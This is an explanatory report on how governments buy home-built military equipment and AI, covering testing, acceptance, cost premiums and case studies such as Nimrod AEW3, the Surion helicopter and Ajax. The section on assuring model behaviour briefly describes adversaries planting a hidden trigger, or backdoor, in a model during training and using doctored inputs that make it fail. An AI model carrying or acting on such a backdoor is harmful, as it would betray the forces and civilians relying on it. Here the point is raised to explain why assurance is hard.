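# Domestic defence procurement and the assurance of home-built military AI

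## What counts as home-built, and what it means to assure military AI

Domestic defence procurement is a government's purchase of weapons and other military equipment from its own country's industry. France and the United States buy most of their major weapons this way, and many smaller states do so for at least a few prized items, such as warships or armoured vehicles. Equipment is *home-built* if firms design or produce it mainly in the buying country, though governments and companies dispute how much of it must be domestic. The usual alternative is to buy *off-the-shelf*, which means buying a system already in service elsewhere with little or no change.

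Several governments now want home-built artificial intelligence (AI) for their armed forces. *Responsible Procurement of Military Artificial Intelligence* (Goussac and Boulanin, 2026), a study for the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI, defines military AI as software that forces use in operations, whether in command and communications, intelligence and surveillance, weapons, or cyber operations. The definition excludes software for services such as payroll and health. Where military AI comes from affects who can cut off the supply and how much the buying ministry can find out about whether it works, which is unusually hard to determine with AI.

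### Why states build at home

The oldest reason is the fear that a foreign supplier, or its government, will stop deliveries. For AI this happened in June 2026. According to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026), the US government told the American developer Anthropic to suspend access to its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for all foreign nationals, inside or outside the United States. To be sure of complying, Anthropic switched both models off for every customer. According to Stanciuc's *US lifts export controls on Anthropic’s Fable 5, clearing the model’s return* (2026), the US Commerce Department lifted the controls within three weeks, and access began to return on 1 July. During the shutdown, customers of the two models had no stock to fall back on, unlike a country that loses its missile supplier but still has missiles in its depots.

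Governments also want control over how they use and change their equipment. JSP 936, the British Ministry of Defence's directive on AI, calls for "Freedom of Action to maintain, modify, upgrade and operate the AI". The phrase appears in *Redesigning UK Defense Procurement for the AI Era* (2026), a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank. Foreign export rules or a supplier's terms can take that freedom away. Buying at home doesn't always protect against restrictive supplier terms, as the dispute between Anthropic and the Pentagon over permitted uses showed.

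Ministers also like domestic defence spending because it creates jobs and can lead to exports, which spread the cost of a design over more buyers. South Korea is the current example of a successful exporter. The Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's *Canada–South Korea Technology Security* (2026) lists its exports of howitzers and tanks to European NATO members and light attack aircraft to Poland and Southeast Asia. Foreign customers tend to ask whether the seller's own army uses a weapon, so a home order helps foreign sales and a failed test at home hurts them.

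This does not mean that home-built equipment works better. A tank from a factory that is safe from foreign embargo can still break down.

### How domestic is domestic?

At one end of the range, a country's own engineers design a system and its own factories make it. *Licence production* is further along the range. A country makes a foreign design at home with the owner's permission, as Mitsubishi did when it built American F-15 fighters for Japan. Local assembly is further still, as at Cameri in Italy, where a plant assembles F-35s largely from sections made in other countries. Even equipment that a country exports as its own may fall in the middle, such as South Korea's FA-50 attack aircraft, which has an American-designed engine.

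These arrangements give firms very different knowledge, though all of them employ local people and can be presented as national. A designer knows why a part has its shape and what happened when the team tried another. A licensee has the drawings, and an assembler may have little more than assembly instructions.

The label "home-built" is even looser when applied to software. Goussac and Boulanin point out that AI is usually part of a larger platform, and that one weapon may contain several AI components. A home-built drone can therefore carry a foreign model. Domestic ownership does not necessarily make a system home-built either. Palantir Korea is a joint venture of the American data firm Palantir and the Korean conglomerate HD Hyundai, which holds 34 per cent. Its revenue nearly doubled in 2025, to 59.3 billion won, and its customers include Korean defence manufacturers. The Asia Pacific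 Foundation of Canada argues that the Korean stake does not remove the dependence, because the core platform and training methods remain under foreign control.

### From requirement to acceptance

The vocabulary of testing is easiest to learn from a simple example, such as an army truck. The army finds it cannot move supplies over bad roads. The ministry turns this need into requirements: five tonnes of load, a cold start at minus 30 degrees, and an average of 3,000 kilometres between serious breakdowns. Firms bid, the ministry picks one, and that firm builds prototypes.

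In a *developer's test*, the firm's engineers drive the prototypes round a track. This test comes early and finds faults cheaply, but the engineers know the truck well, look after it well and want it to pass. Later comes an *operational test*, in which the intended users test the truck in realistic conditions. Soldiers load a dozen trucks as they would in service and drive them for weeks through mud and darkness, while army mechanics do the repairs.

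Suppose that the trucks now average 2,000 kilometres between breakdowns. The ministry has to consider *acceptance*, its formal decision that a system meets its requirements or is ready for service. It can refuse the truck. It can grant a *waiver*, which is permission to accept or use a system that has not met a requirement. The waiver might last two years and depend on the promise of a better gearbox. Or the ministry can rewrite the requirement to say 2,000 kilometres, so that the truck passes and no waiver appears in the file. Anyone who compares test records from different countries has to check whether requirements were changed in this way.

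The aim is *assurance*, which means justified confidence, based on evidence, that a system does what it should and not what it should not. *A Framework for the Assurance of AI-Enabled Systems* (Kapusta, Jin and colleagues, 2025), from the US Defense Department and two research organisations that serve it, limits this confidence to use within a defined scope. The confidence must last for the system's whole life, but it allows for some risk, since nobody can show a system to be free of it. The paper also calls for an explicit argument that links the evidence to the claim. For the truck, this argument is short: these vehicles drove so many kilometres, on roads like those they will meet in service, and broke down so many times.

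### Why a model's behaviour is harder to assure

An AI *model* is essentially a very long calculation. It turns an input (such as an aerial photograph or a typed question) into numbers, combines them in many steps with a stored set of other numbers, the *weights*, and turns the result into an output, such as the word "tank" or three pages of text. Engineers set the weights by training the model rather than choosing them one by one. In training, a computer typically starts with random weights, runs an example through the model, measures how far the output is from the desired one, and adjusts the weights slightly to reduce the error. It repeats this over an enormous number of examples. *Fine-tuning* is further training of an existing model for a particular use, on a much smaller set of examples, such as a ministry's own drone footage.

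*Model behaviour* means what the model does across the situations it may meet, including rare and hostile ones. The truck's short argument does not carry over to it, because test results support a claim about model behaviour only if the trials are a fair sample of what the system will meet in service. If they are, and the system fails with probability *p* on each independent trial, the chance that *n* trials in a row all succeed is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. That chance is 5 per cent when *n* ≈ 3/*p*, so 3,000 trials without a failure would support the claim, with 95 per cent confidence, that the system fails less than once in a thousand times.

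Tests of a truck can roughly match the conditions it will meet in service, because roads vary in a limited number of ways. A model that picks out vehicles in photographs will meet smoke, snow, new paint and vehicles that were not in its training set. It will also meet an enemy who is searching for images that make it fail, and its average failure rate is a poor guide to how it will perform against that enemy. Kapusta and colleagues note that small changes to an input can change the output chaotically, that no formal theory guarantees the behaviour of such models, and that testers may need more data than anyone can feasibly collect. They imagine a safety board that confirms a robot's mechanical reliability but never learns that a doctored image could make the robot move dangerously. The board could properly carry out every check it would use for a truck and still miss this danger.

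An opponent who can tamper with training may also compromise the model before delivery by planting a *hidden trigger*, or backdoor, which is an input that causes behaviour the model does not otherwise show. Ordinary tests will almost never include that input.

Military AI also becomes harder to assure over time. A truck ages in ways that mechanics understand, but a model can become less reliable even if nobody changes its weights, because the world it works on moves away from the one it trained on. CSIS warns that a system that tested well can fail six months into operational use. Usually, somebody does change the weights or replace the model. The Pentagon's AI strategy of January 2026, as the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada describes it, requires vendors to be able to give military users their latest models within 30 days of public release. Even with the same weights, a model will behave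 differently if its instructions, reference documents or camera change. Acceptance is therefore no longer a single event, and Goussac and Boulanin observe that the phases of AI procurement often run in parallel and repeat.

Engineers also cannot read a model's design as they would a drawing. When a truck's axle cracks, an engineer can look up the part and calculate the load on it. A model's weights determine how it responds to any input, but a person who opens the file sees billions of numbers. Researchers can trace some of what happens inside a model, but not enough to do without testing. A ministry that holds the weights can therefore experiment on the model, which is useful but much less so than having a set of drawings.

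### Four ways to get a model

An *open-weight* model is one whose weights anyone may download, run and alter. The developer of a *closed* model keeps the weights and lets others use the model through a service. A ministry that wants a model has four main choices.

| Route | Who trained the model | Where it runs | What a foreign government or firm can stop |
|---|---|---|---|
| Home-trained | A domestic developer, from the start | At home | Chips and other inputs |
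| Home-adapted | A foreign developer; a domestic one fine-tuned it | At home | Future versions, but not the copy in hand |
| Foreign closed model, hosted at home | A foreign developer | At home, on the developer's terms | Updates and support, and possibly the licence |
| Foreign model as a remote service | A foreign developer | On the supplier's computers | Everything, at once |

The *home-trained* model is the counterpart of a domestic design. Few countries have a developer able to train a strong one; the usual European example is France, with Mistral. The *home-adapted* model resembles licence production only loosely, because a licensee gets drawings and usually help from the original designer, whereas an open-weight model may come with little account of what went into it. Hosting a closed model at home protects the ministry's data and keeps the service running if a cable breaks, but it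 does not make the model domestic. Alwin Magimay of PA Consulting makes the same distinction in SC Media UK's *Breaking Down The UK Government’s AI Sovereignty Plan*, where he says that a country whose best models belong to foreign companies may have "operational sovereignty, but not strategic sovereignty".

A single system can also combine these routes. On 2 December 2026 Britain announced a £3.1 million contract with the British firm Arondite for Sovereign Harness. According to the Cabinet Office's *British AI to strengthen defence and cut government costs* (2026), the project will let the armed forces swap models from a wide range of suppliers without replacing the underlying systems. The harness is home-built, but much of the behaviour will come from whichever model it is using, so each swap calls for fresh assurance evidence.

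### What Britain and South Korea are asking for

That contract is part of a larger British effort. The science and technology department runs a £500 million Sovereign AI Unit, which supports British AI companies with investment, computing power and research money. The unit named its first companies on 16 April 2026, according to the International Trade Administration's *UK AI Sovereign Fund Grant* (2026). CSIS says the unit aims to reduce reliance on foreign providers for AI that matters to security.

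Alongside the money, the UK Government's *British shipbuilding, steel, AI and energy infrastructure to be prioritised*, an announcement of 26 March 2026, promised to favour British business in those four sectors "where necessary to protect our national security", and discussed jobs at length. CSIS summarises this as an order to prioritise British suppliers. The detailed rules, which followed in June, are much weaker. Under the UK Government's *Guidance to Procurement Policy Note 025* (2026), departments must decide case by case whether national security justifies setting aside the normal rules on competition. They may then limit bidding to British firms, but they must record their reasons in writing and respect trade agreements, and they may not use the exemption to win economic benefits for themselves. The guidance covers AI purchases of £5 million or more in three categories, none of which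 mentions weapons or military operations: hardware, AI in critical national infrastructure, and AI that handles sensitive personal information.

The guidance justifies including AI on the grounds that Britain cannot guarantee "the continuity of access required for national security" without enough control over computing infrastructure. This is an argument about supply, and the guidance does not claim that a British model would behave better or that a ministry would know more about how it behaves.

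The Korean case for sovereignty goes further into the technology. In November 2025 the Korea Institute for Defense Analyses, the country's main defence think tank, argued that models, data infrastructure, workforce and industrial base must all operate under domestic law without leading to isolation, a balance it calls "controlled openness". According to the Asia Pacific Foundation of Canada's account of the idea, a country should take the best components from several sources, including foreign ones, and keep final control over critical systems and data. Relying on a single Korean vendor would only replace foreign lock-in with a domestic monopoly. This position is more careful than a simple preference for local firms, because it recognises that a domestic supplier can also lock in its customer. But it too is mainly about control, and a ministry can have full control of a model it has barely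 tested.

The question is whether a model's origin improves the evidence about its behaviour, or only the buyer's control over supply. Control over supply can also affect the evidence. *UK to call for AI security as White House reverses ban* (Butcher, 2026) relays press reports that in October 2026 the White House reversed a decision that had blocked British officials from testing advanced American models. While such a block lasts, a government that depends on foreign models loses evidence along with access. No foreign government can impose that block on a model trained at home. But even when testing is allowed, somebody has to pay for the tests, run them honestly and act on a bad result, and governments that bought their tanks and aircraft at home have often found each of those difficult.

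## Cost and delay in home production, and the money left for testing

A country that designs its own weapons has to pay for the development and the tests itself, and it often has only a small order to spread that money over. The cost of one unit is

unit cost = *V* + (*D* + *T*)/*N*

where *V* is the cost of producing each unit, *D* the cost of development, *T* the cost of testing and *N* the number of units. The factory incurs *V* again with every vehicle. Development and testing cost much the same whether ten vehicles follow or a thousand.

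In an invented example, an armoured vehicle costs 600 million to develop, 120 million to test and 5 million per vehicle to produce. Testing adds 2 million to the price of each vehicle for an army that buys 60, and 0.2 million for an army that buys 600. With production and development included, the army buying 60 pays 17 million per vehicle and the army buying 600 pays 6.2 million.

Now suppose that development overruns by a tenth, or 60 million, and the finance ministry refuses to add money. The small army can give up 12 of its 60 vehicles, or it can halve the test programme. The large army can cover the same overrun by giving up 12 of its 600 vehicles, which hardly anyone would notice. Operational tests also come late, when most of the overrun has already happened and a factory full of workers is waiting for the production order. People outside the programme are much less likely to notice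 that the trials were six weeks shorter than that a fifth of the fleet is missing.

Cutting an order also saves proportionally less money than the cut in numbers. Britain reduced its order for the E-7, a radar aircraft made by Boeing, from five to three. According to UK Defence Journal, the House of Commons Defence Committee found that this 40 per cent cut saved only 12 per cent of the acquisition cost. If the whole saving came from buying two fewer aircraft, each of the five accounted for about 6 per cent of the original cost, and the remaining 70 per cent or so was fixed. The E-7 is an import, so a small buyer can face large fixed costs when buying from abroad too.

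Still, an importer usually shares *D* and *T* with other customers, and the seller's own government has often paid most of both. A buyer who adds 60 vehicles to a foreign production run of 600 pays close to the large army's price for a vehicle that army has already tested. The buyer then has to pay only for tests in conditions that the large army never meets.

### What Australia pays for its own warships

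The best-known estimate of the extra cost comes from the American research organisation RAND. *Australia's Naval Shipbuilding Enterprise* (Birkler, Schank and colleagues, 2015) found that warships cost 30 to 40 per cent more to build in Australia than similar ships abroad. It used public and proprietary data and a survey of industry representatives. For individual types of ship, the premium ranged from 20 to 45 per cent, according to Ziesing's *Shipbuilding report from RAND released*. RAND's figure is more than ten years old, but the premium may be long-standing. *Australian Naval Procurement Cycles* (Markowski, Hall and Wylie, 2008) cites a 1986 parliamentary review that put it at about 30 per cent for two locally built frigates.

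Birkler and colleagues thought Australia could halve the premium. It would have to start a new large warship every 18 months to two years, so that shipyards kept their skilled workers between orders. It would also have to begin construction with mature designs, make few changes afterwards, and persuade the industry to keep improving its methods.

The government had told RAND to leave submarines out of its estimate, and South Australia's defence industries minister, Martin Hamilton-Smith, argued in *Premium cost of local shipbuilding exaggerated because subs excluded* that the premium was overblown for that reason. Ziesing noted that RAND had also left out tax receipts and the value of sovereignty, and thought the comparison focused too much on the United States. RAND did see strategic benefits in controlling production, including independence from foreign sources and the ability to alter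 and maintain ships at home, according to a Senate committee's summary in the Parliament of Australia's *National long term planning*.

A more damaging objection was that keeping the shipyards busy would save little. RAND had suggested building four patrol vessels to keep workers employed until the next frigates. *Naval deconstruction* (2015), published on The Strategist, the Australian Strategic Policy Institute's commentary site, estimated that this would save A$89 million in labour on the frigates, while the four vessels would cost about A$890 million. If that estimate is right, most of the promised saving has to come from mature designs and better practice. A true continuous programme would also require Australia to replace ships early or enlarge the fleet, and it would leave the navy with a single shipbuilder sheltered from competition.

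The government adopted the continuous programme anyway, in August 2015, and brought forward construction of the patrol vessels to keep the workforce together. In 2018 the Australian National Audit Office (ANAO) reported that nobody had established whether this was a cost-effective way to keep the workers. Ministers had also approved the vessels without reliable estimates of their maintenance costs, because the schedule was compressed. ANAO recommended that the defence department work out whether the whole shipbuilding plan was affordable, but the department disagreed with the recommendation.

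ANAO's *2024–25 Major Projects Report* records that the vessels joined the official list of Projects of Concern in October 2023, after delays to construction and to the support system, and that the government cut the order from 12 to six in February 2024. In 2024–25 the project spent A$114 million more than its revised estimate. The department attributed the increase to payments to settle commercial issues, including claims over the reduced order. The schedule that suited the shipyard had forced decisions before the information was ready, though it was not the only possible cause of the project's problems.

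### Nimrod AEW3

Britain's attempt to build an airborne radar station is among the most expensive failures of home procurement. In the mid-1970s the Royal Air Force relied on ageing Shackleton aircraft to detect low-flying attackers. NATO was discussing a common fleet of Boeing E-3As, also known as AWACS, large jets with a rotating radar dish above the fuselage. Fred Mulley, the defence secretary, told Parliament that Britain would not buy the Boeing for itself but would contribute to a NATO force, according to *Airborne early warning systems* in Hansard, the official record of debates. As a fallback, the ministry kept a plan to put a new British radar and computer system into Nimrod patrol aircraft it already owned.

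NATO postponed its decision twice. On 31 March 1977 Mulley announced that Britain would wait no longer and would develop the Nimrod. Hansard (1977) records his reasons: the Shackletons would not remain effective much longer, NATO might never agree, and Britain would lose the skills of its specialist aircrews. Jobs were also a factor, and Mulley accepted that the Nimrod would bring 5,000 to 6,000 more of them than the NATO scheme. He told MPs that he expected the Nimrod to cost more than Britain's share of the NATO fleet and to lack some of the Boeing's command functions, although the Los Angeles Times' *AWACS Decision Deals Blow to British Industry* later described it as a cheaper alternative.

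Almost every MP who spoke welcomed the decision, and hardly any asked whether the system would work. Much of the development work remained, so there was little to test. Mulley told MPs that he had relied heavily on what the firms and their employees promised about the system's performance and cost.

The plan was for 11 aircraft, with the first available for training in May 1982 and for operations in April 1984. British Aerospace supplied the airframes as its contract required, but the electronics from GEC Avionics did not work properly. The Los Angeles Times reported that the radar malfunctioned and the computer overloaded. The ministry had chosen an airframe it already had, and the engineers had to fit the radar to it. Australian Aviation's *AEW & AWACS* traces many of the problems to this choice, because the aircraft was too small to provide the space, cooling and electrical power that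 such a radar needs.

By early 1986 both dates had long passed. The government gave GEC six months to show progress and made the company share the financial risk. It then invited final offers from GEC and Boeing. GEC offered to deliver three aircraft in 1987 at the standard of its existing trials aircraft, six by mid-1990 that would still lack a secure data link, and all 11 at full standard by September 1993.

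George Younger, by then defence secretary, announced his decision to the Commons on 18 December. According to Hansard (1986), the first offer was worthless because the system was not good enough even for training. Recent flight trials had given inconsistent results, well short of what the air force had asked for in 1977. Younger's scientific and military advisers all agreed that the system was unlikely to meet the requirement before the mid-1990s, "if then". Since 1977, the ministry had made the requirement harder only by adding in-flight refuelling.

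Younger cancelled the Nimrod after the ministry had spent £660 million. Hansard (1986) also records a figure of about £930 million, given by another minister a month earlier, which included tax and money committed but not yet spent. Britain ordered six E-3As for £860 million, with the first due in 1991. The order cost £200 million more than finishing the 11 Nimrods would have, though GEC might not have been able to finish them. Britain had turned to the Nimrod because NATO was undecided, but by then NATO was flying its own E-3As.

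The original contract had made it hard to hold anyone to account. Younger concluded that a ministry should settle clear specifications and acceptance criteria as early as possible. But the case is weaker evidence against British industry than it looks. An MP pointed out in the same debate that GEC Avionics had just won a $70 million order from the US Air Force for an advanced cockpit display. The company could build good equipment but failed at a large, very new system in an unsuitable aircraft.

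### Home-built or merely new?

Home programmes are often new designs, because a government content with an existing design can usually buy it from the country that already makes it. The failure of a project like the Nimrod may therefore be due to home production, the new design, or both. Such projects are also famous because they failed, so collecting more of them would show that home programmes can go badly, but not how often they do or whether imports do better.

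One way to separate the causes is to look at home production of an existing design, such as India's production of the Hawk, a British jet trainer. India's 2004 contract covered 66 aircraft, of which BAE Systems would supply 24 complete and the state-owned Hindustan Aeronautics Limited (HAL) would make the rest under licence. India's Comptroller and Auditor General (CAG) found in *Report No.19 of 2017* (2017) that HAL delivered the aircraft late. The auditor also criticised the air force for problems that importing every aircraft would not have prevented. According to DNA's *CAG raps IAF over purchase of Hawk aircraft in 2004*, the air force bought the Hawk against requirements that it had not reviewed since 1987, and took 22 years to conclude the deal.

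HAL also designed its own jet trainer, for the middle stage of pilots' training, and that project fell more than 20 years behind. According to ThePrint, the auditor attributed the delay to HAL misjudging the thrust it needed, choosing the wrong engine, and planning poorly for the work on stalls and spins. HAL delivered the Hawk late too, but the new design caused more basic trouble because another company had already made the Hawk safe to fly.

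Australia had better results with two frigates it ordered from a Melbourne yard in the 1980s, to an American design already in service. Markowski and colleagues report that the yard, which the government sold during the project, launched both ships ahead of schedule and kept to the original cost estimate, excluding the cost of the sale. About three quarters of the total cost went to local industry. The estimate already included the 30 per cent premium, so the ships were still expensive. Four earlier frigates of the same class, imported from the United States, arrived mostly on time but went well over budget, partly because of inflation and exchange rates.

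The Collins submarines came next and were also built in Australia. Markowski and colleagues attribute the submarines' main early problem to the combat data system. The navy had asked for a new system developed to its own requirements, although it could have bought an existing one. By 1993 it was clear that the designer, the American firm Rockwell, could not meet the specification.

These cases suggest that novelty matters more than origin, but half a dozen projects are too few to prove much. The most useful broader figures come from ANAO's yearly reports, which for some time classed projects as off-the-shelf, off-the-shelf but modified for Australia, or developmental. The Strategist's *Graph of the week* (2014) and *The auditor's latest view of defence acquisition* (2015) calculated how far each group overran its planned schedule.

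| Type of project | Average overrun, 2012–13 | Average overrun, 2013–14 | Projects, 2013–14 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Off-the-shelf | about 2% | 7.4% | 8 |
| Modified for Australia | just under 50% | 34% | 16 |
| Developmental | 92% | 60.4% | 6 |

The order is the same in both years, but the size of the gap differs. Much of the 7.4 per cent comes from one torpedo, which the submarines' docking schedule delayed. Without that torpedo, the average falls below 3 per cent.

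Modified purchases did much worse than unmodified ones. Stephen Gumley, who once ran Australia's defence purchasing agency, had a rule that two off-the-shelf systems joined together are not off-the-shelf. For example, Australia's Super Seasprite helicopters combined flight and combat systems, weapons and sensors from several suppliers, and the country spent A$1.4 billion on them without getting a usable capability.

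Misclassification could also exaggerate the difference. The defence magazine ADBR quotes ANAO's finding that officials at first wrongly classed the MRH90 helicopter as off-the-shelf. By 2018–19 the project was 89 months late. If officials reclassify projects as developmental only after they run into trouble, the off-the-shelf group will look punctual because its late projects have been removed.

None of these categories shows where a system came from. The Melbourne frigates followed an existing design, while the F-35 was a developmental import. ANAO's latest figures group projects by how Australia bought them, which is closer to grouping them by origin. They give the share of promised capability that the defence department was highly confident of delivering, averaged over reports since 2020–21. The share was 98.9 per cent for purchases through the US government's military sales programme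 and 99.6 per cent for other agreements with foreign governments, which typically cover weapons still in development. It was 94.8 per cent for everything else, a group that includes the home-built projects but also direct contracts with commercial suppliers for developmental work.

Projects bought through agreements with foreign governments are often new and still had the best figure, which is a reason to doubt that novelty explains everything. But the latest report includes only three such projects, and the percentages are the department's own forecasts. They also measure delivery against a promised scope that can be reduced. In 2018 the department moved A$1.5 billion of work out of the F-35 project but left the money in the project's budget.

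A better data series may never become available. The department withheld information on 19 of the 21 projects in the latest report, compared with four in 2021–22. It also set new target dates for some projects, which erased their recorded delays. *Defence project audit shelved* (Packham, 2026) reports that the responsible parliamentary committee has ended the yearly report because the department had classified so much of the information. Any comparison of Australia's current home-built ships with its imports will have to rely on audits of single projects.

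The evidence suggests that building at home in small numbers costs more, by about a third in Australia, and that new designs run late wherever they come from. A government can avoid most of that delay by building an existing design at home. It is harder to tell whether the extra cost comes out of the test budget, because ANAO analyses cost, schedule and scope but does not report spending on tests. Delay is also an ambiguous sign of whether testing was cut, since a project can run late because somebody refused to shorten the trials. ANAO attributes a 17-month slip in the last F-35 deliveries mainly to software testing.

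### Fixed costs when copies are free

For an AI model, *V* is close to zero. A ministry can copy the weights to a thousand computers for almost nothing, although it still has to pay for the computers. Nearly all the cost of the model itself is in training, *D*, and evaluation, *T*. A small country that trains its own model pays for both alone, while a foreign developer with a large commercial business spreads its training costs over all its customers.

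The army could cover an overrun on its armoured vehicles by buying 12 fewer, but a ministry saves nothing by making fewer copies of a model. Suppose, again with invented figures, that a ministry budgets 300 million to train a model at home and 30 million to evaluate it, and that training runs a tenth over budget. The ministry then has to find another 30 million, settle for a smaller model, or give up the evaluation. The evaluation budget is therefore more at risk than a vehicle's test budget, unless the ministry sets it aside before training begins.

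Importing a model can save a ministry only part of the cost of evaluation. The developer has a commercial reason to pay for tests of faults that matter to every customer, such as inventing facts or ignoring instructions. The ministry has to pay for tests specific to its own task, such as whether a model can tell a tank from a lorry in snow, whether the model is foreign or domestic, because no bank or hospital will. If the 30 million divides into 20 million for general faults and 10 million for military ones, an importer still has to pay at least the 10 million. It has to pay that again for each new version, and repeating the evaluation every month would cost 120 million a year.

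Testing a model can also be much cheaper than a vehicle trial. Trucks need drivers, fuel and weeks of driving through mud, whereas a computer can run 3,000 recorded images through a model in minutes and repeat the test after every change. The expensive part is getting images that resemble the next war and people who can identify what they show. Once a ministry has paid for a good set of test cases, it can use them on both domestic and foreign models, though it will need new cases as the enemy changes.

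The Australian figures on novelty could help a ministry compare the routes to a model, even if the percentages do not transfer. Training a model from scratch is a developmental project. Fine-tuning a foreign one resembles a modified purchase, and in Australia those ran much later than buyers of a nearly finished product might expect. Gumley's rule also applies to Britain's Sovereign Harness, which has interchangeable models, because each swap creates a new combination even if the model has worked well elsewhere.

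Small countries could share these costs with allies, as NATO's members did with the E-3A. That precedent is only partly encouraging, because Britain lost patience after two postponements and worked on the Nimrod for the next nine years. Allies could share evaluation more easily than aircraft, because they would not have to agree on what to buy. One could build tests for Arctic imagery and another for ships, and each could run all the tests on whatever model it had chosen. Each would still have to trust the others to keep the test cases secret, since an enemy who obtained them would learn what the tests leave out.

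## How governments respond when a home-built system fails its tests

A ministry that has budgeted for tests must still decide what to do when a late trial goes badly. By then jobs depend on the programme, ministers have announced a date, the army has planned its training around the new equipment, and nobody has ordered an alternative. Officials let deliveries continue while the firm works on a fix, tell soldiers to use the equipment only within certain limits, or change the definition of "ready". They hardly ever say that they will ignore the test. Any of these three responses can be right, depending on what the officials knew at the time and who carried the risk.

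### The Surion helicopter

South Korea's Surion is a troop-carrying helicopter that Korea Aerospace Industries (KAI) developed with help from the European manufacturer Eurocopter. The army was already flying it when testers took it to the United States in the winter of 2015–16 to see how it coped with ice, which can build up around a helicopter's engine intakes, break off and damage the engine. The Surion failed 29 of 101 requirements.

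South Korea's state procurement agency stopped deliveries of KAI's helicopters in August 2016. It let them resume in December, after KAI promised to solve the engine icing problem by June 2018. In July 2017 the state auditor, the Board of Audit and Inspection, criticised the agency for resuming deliveries before KAI had fixed the fault. The auditor connected engine icing with accidents in 2015, including a crash, and asked prosecutors to investigate the agency's head and two other officials.

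KAI eventually fixed the icing problem. After further trials in the United States, the president's office said in July 2018 that it was completely solved. The day before, a marine version of the Surion had crashed, killing five people. A badly made rotor part caused the crash, which was unrelated to icing.

The agency's gamble therefore succeeded, at least on the requirement that the helicopter had failed. But crews bore the safety risk during the winters before the fix. An army can reduce that risk by forbidding flights in icy cloud, but then it cannot use the helicopter on some days when it might need it. Continued production also adds to the number of aircraft that will need modifying later.

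### How Ajax kept its date

Britain's Ajax is a family of tracked armoured vehicles, meant mainly for reconnaissance. It counts as home-built because the American-owned firm General Dynamics builds it in Merthyr Tydfil in south Wales, where the firm employs about 700 people, according to LBC. The design derives from ASCOD, an existing European vehicle, and ministers approved the purchase as a modified off-the-shelf vehicle. The army then set so many requirements, some 1,200, that the ministry's most senior civil servant later described the result as "effectively a bespoke vehicle".

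That admission appears in the first of two independent reviews of the programme. The defence secretary asked Clive Sheldon, a senior barrister, to find out why reports of problems had moved so slowly through the ministry. Sheldon (2023), in *Report of the Armoured Cavalry Programme (Ajax) Lessons Learned Review*, traces the trouble to a promise that the first unit would be ready in July 2020. By the end of 2018 the ministry's procurement agency was forecasting a delay of more than a year. The programme kept the date but lowered the standard for readiness, accepting fewer and less capable vehicles. The note informing the ministry's approvals committee of the new contract terms did not make this explicit.

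The programme could not meet even the easier target. The army's own programme director put the chance of meeting it at 30 per cent in July 2019 and at 10 per cent by September. Reports to head office still described it as "challenging" but "achievable". In January 2020 eight of the eleven critical milestones for the previous year were still incomplete, and General Dynamics had delivered no vehicles.

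Government scientists raised safety concerns about the Ajax vehicle from 2018 to 2020 that the procurement agency did not resolve to their satisfaction. In December 2019 the agency and General Dynamics signed a *safety case*, a document that uses evidence to argue that a vehicle is safe. In an unusual qualification, they accepted that the evidence did not fully show that Ajax was "Safe by Design", but held that it would be "Safe to Operate" if crews kept to certain limits. The trials unit used a calculator to keep crews' exposure to noise and vibration within those limits.

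The limits did not protect the crews. Between June 2020 and June 2021 the commanding officer of the trials unit counted 167 incidents of pain, harm or injury, all of which happened while the controls indicated that the crews were safe. An engineering review in May 2021 found that the calculator relied on incomplete data. A month later a vehicle-testing company reported that vibration exceeded permitted levels in every crew position within a very short time, and the army stopped all use of the vehicles. General Dynamics disputed the findings.

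Sheldon found that some project staff had dismissed the crews' complaints as "anecdotal". The crews were highly experienced, but the agency wanted formal injury reports and measurements before it would raise the alarm. General Dynamics had also said that the vehicles met the standard and that its own crews had no such problems. In effect, a lieutenant colonel was left with the job of halting the army's largest programme, while his superiors each assumed that somebody would tell them if the problems were serious. Ministers first heard about the noise and vibration in November 2020. In February 2021, a senior officer told a parliamentary committee that work to build the vehicles was "progressing extremely well".

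The qualified safety case is in effect a waiver, and it has a weakness that many waivers share. When a ministry accepts a vehicle on condition that crews follow a procedure, it replaces the claim that the vehicle is safe with the claim that the procedure will keep people safe, which also needs evidence. The restrictions also accumulate. By September 2021, the vehicles had 27 limitations on their use, 22 of them related to safety (National Audit Office, 2022).

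### Ready on 5 November 2025

The ministry told MPs in January 2023 that it had found a workable solution to the noise and vibration, and that Ajax had passed its user trials. On 4 November 2025, Luke Pollard, the minister for defence readiness, took the unusual step of asking the programme's responsible officer, the head of the army and several other senior people to reassure him about the vehicle's safety. Pollard (2025) told Parliament that they did so in writing. The ministry declared the first vehicles ready for operations on 5 November.

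Just over a week later the vehicles went on an exercise called Titan Storm, on Salisbury Plain. The army halted it after eight days because 33 soldiers had symptoms that suggested injury from noise and vibration, according to *UK MoD to spend another £2.2 billion to fix Ajax* (Felstead, 2026). *‘Angry is an understatement’* (Markson, 2026) puts the number at 35. In January 2026 the minister withdrew the declaration of readiness and removed the responsible officer. Markson quotes the minister's explanation that briefings to ministers "did not reflect the full breadth" of the safety risks.

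The army then defended the vehicle. Pollard (2026) reported in April that its investigators had found a combination of causes for the symptoms rather than a single one. Lieutenant General Anna-Lee Reilly went further and told MPs that crews had not operated or maintained the vehicles properly, and that Ajax was safe when used as designed, according to Forces News' *Army blames Ajax safety incident on armoured vehicle not being operated properly*. Even if she is right, this is a poor defence, because a vehicle that makes its crews ill when a normal unit looks after it in the normal way has failed by the standard of an operational test.

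The second independent review, by the engineering and project specialist Jonathan Simcock, appeared on 30 November 2026. Felstead quotes its finding that the quality of the vehicles in November 2025 was "well short" of what real operations would have required. Simcock found a great many design and build faults that made the vehicles unreliable, hard to operate and maintain, and impractical for training. Better crew training could not have fixed most of these faults.

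Deliveries carried on for much of this time. Shephard Media's *UK plans to adopt “phased approach to restarting” British Army Ajax programme* reports that after the investigation the government decided to start accepting vehicles again. By September 2026 the ministry had accepted 227 of the 589 on order, according to Καραϊωσηφίδης (2026), in *Βρετανικό τεθωρακισμένο Ajax*, an article in a Greek defence magazine. Simcock had not yet reported on what was wrong with the vehicles.

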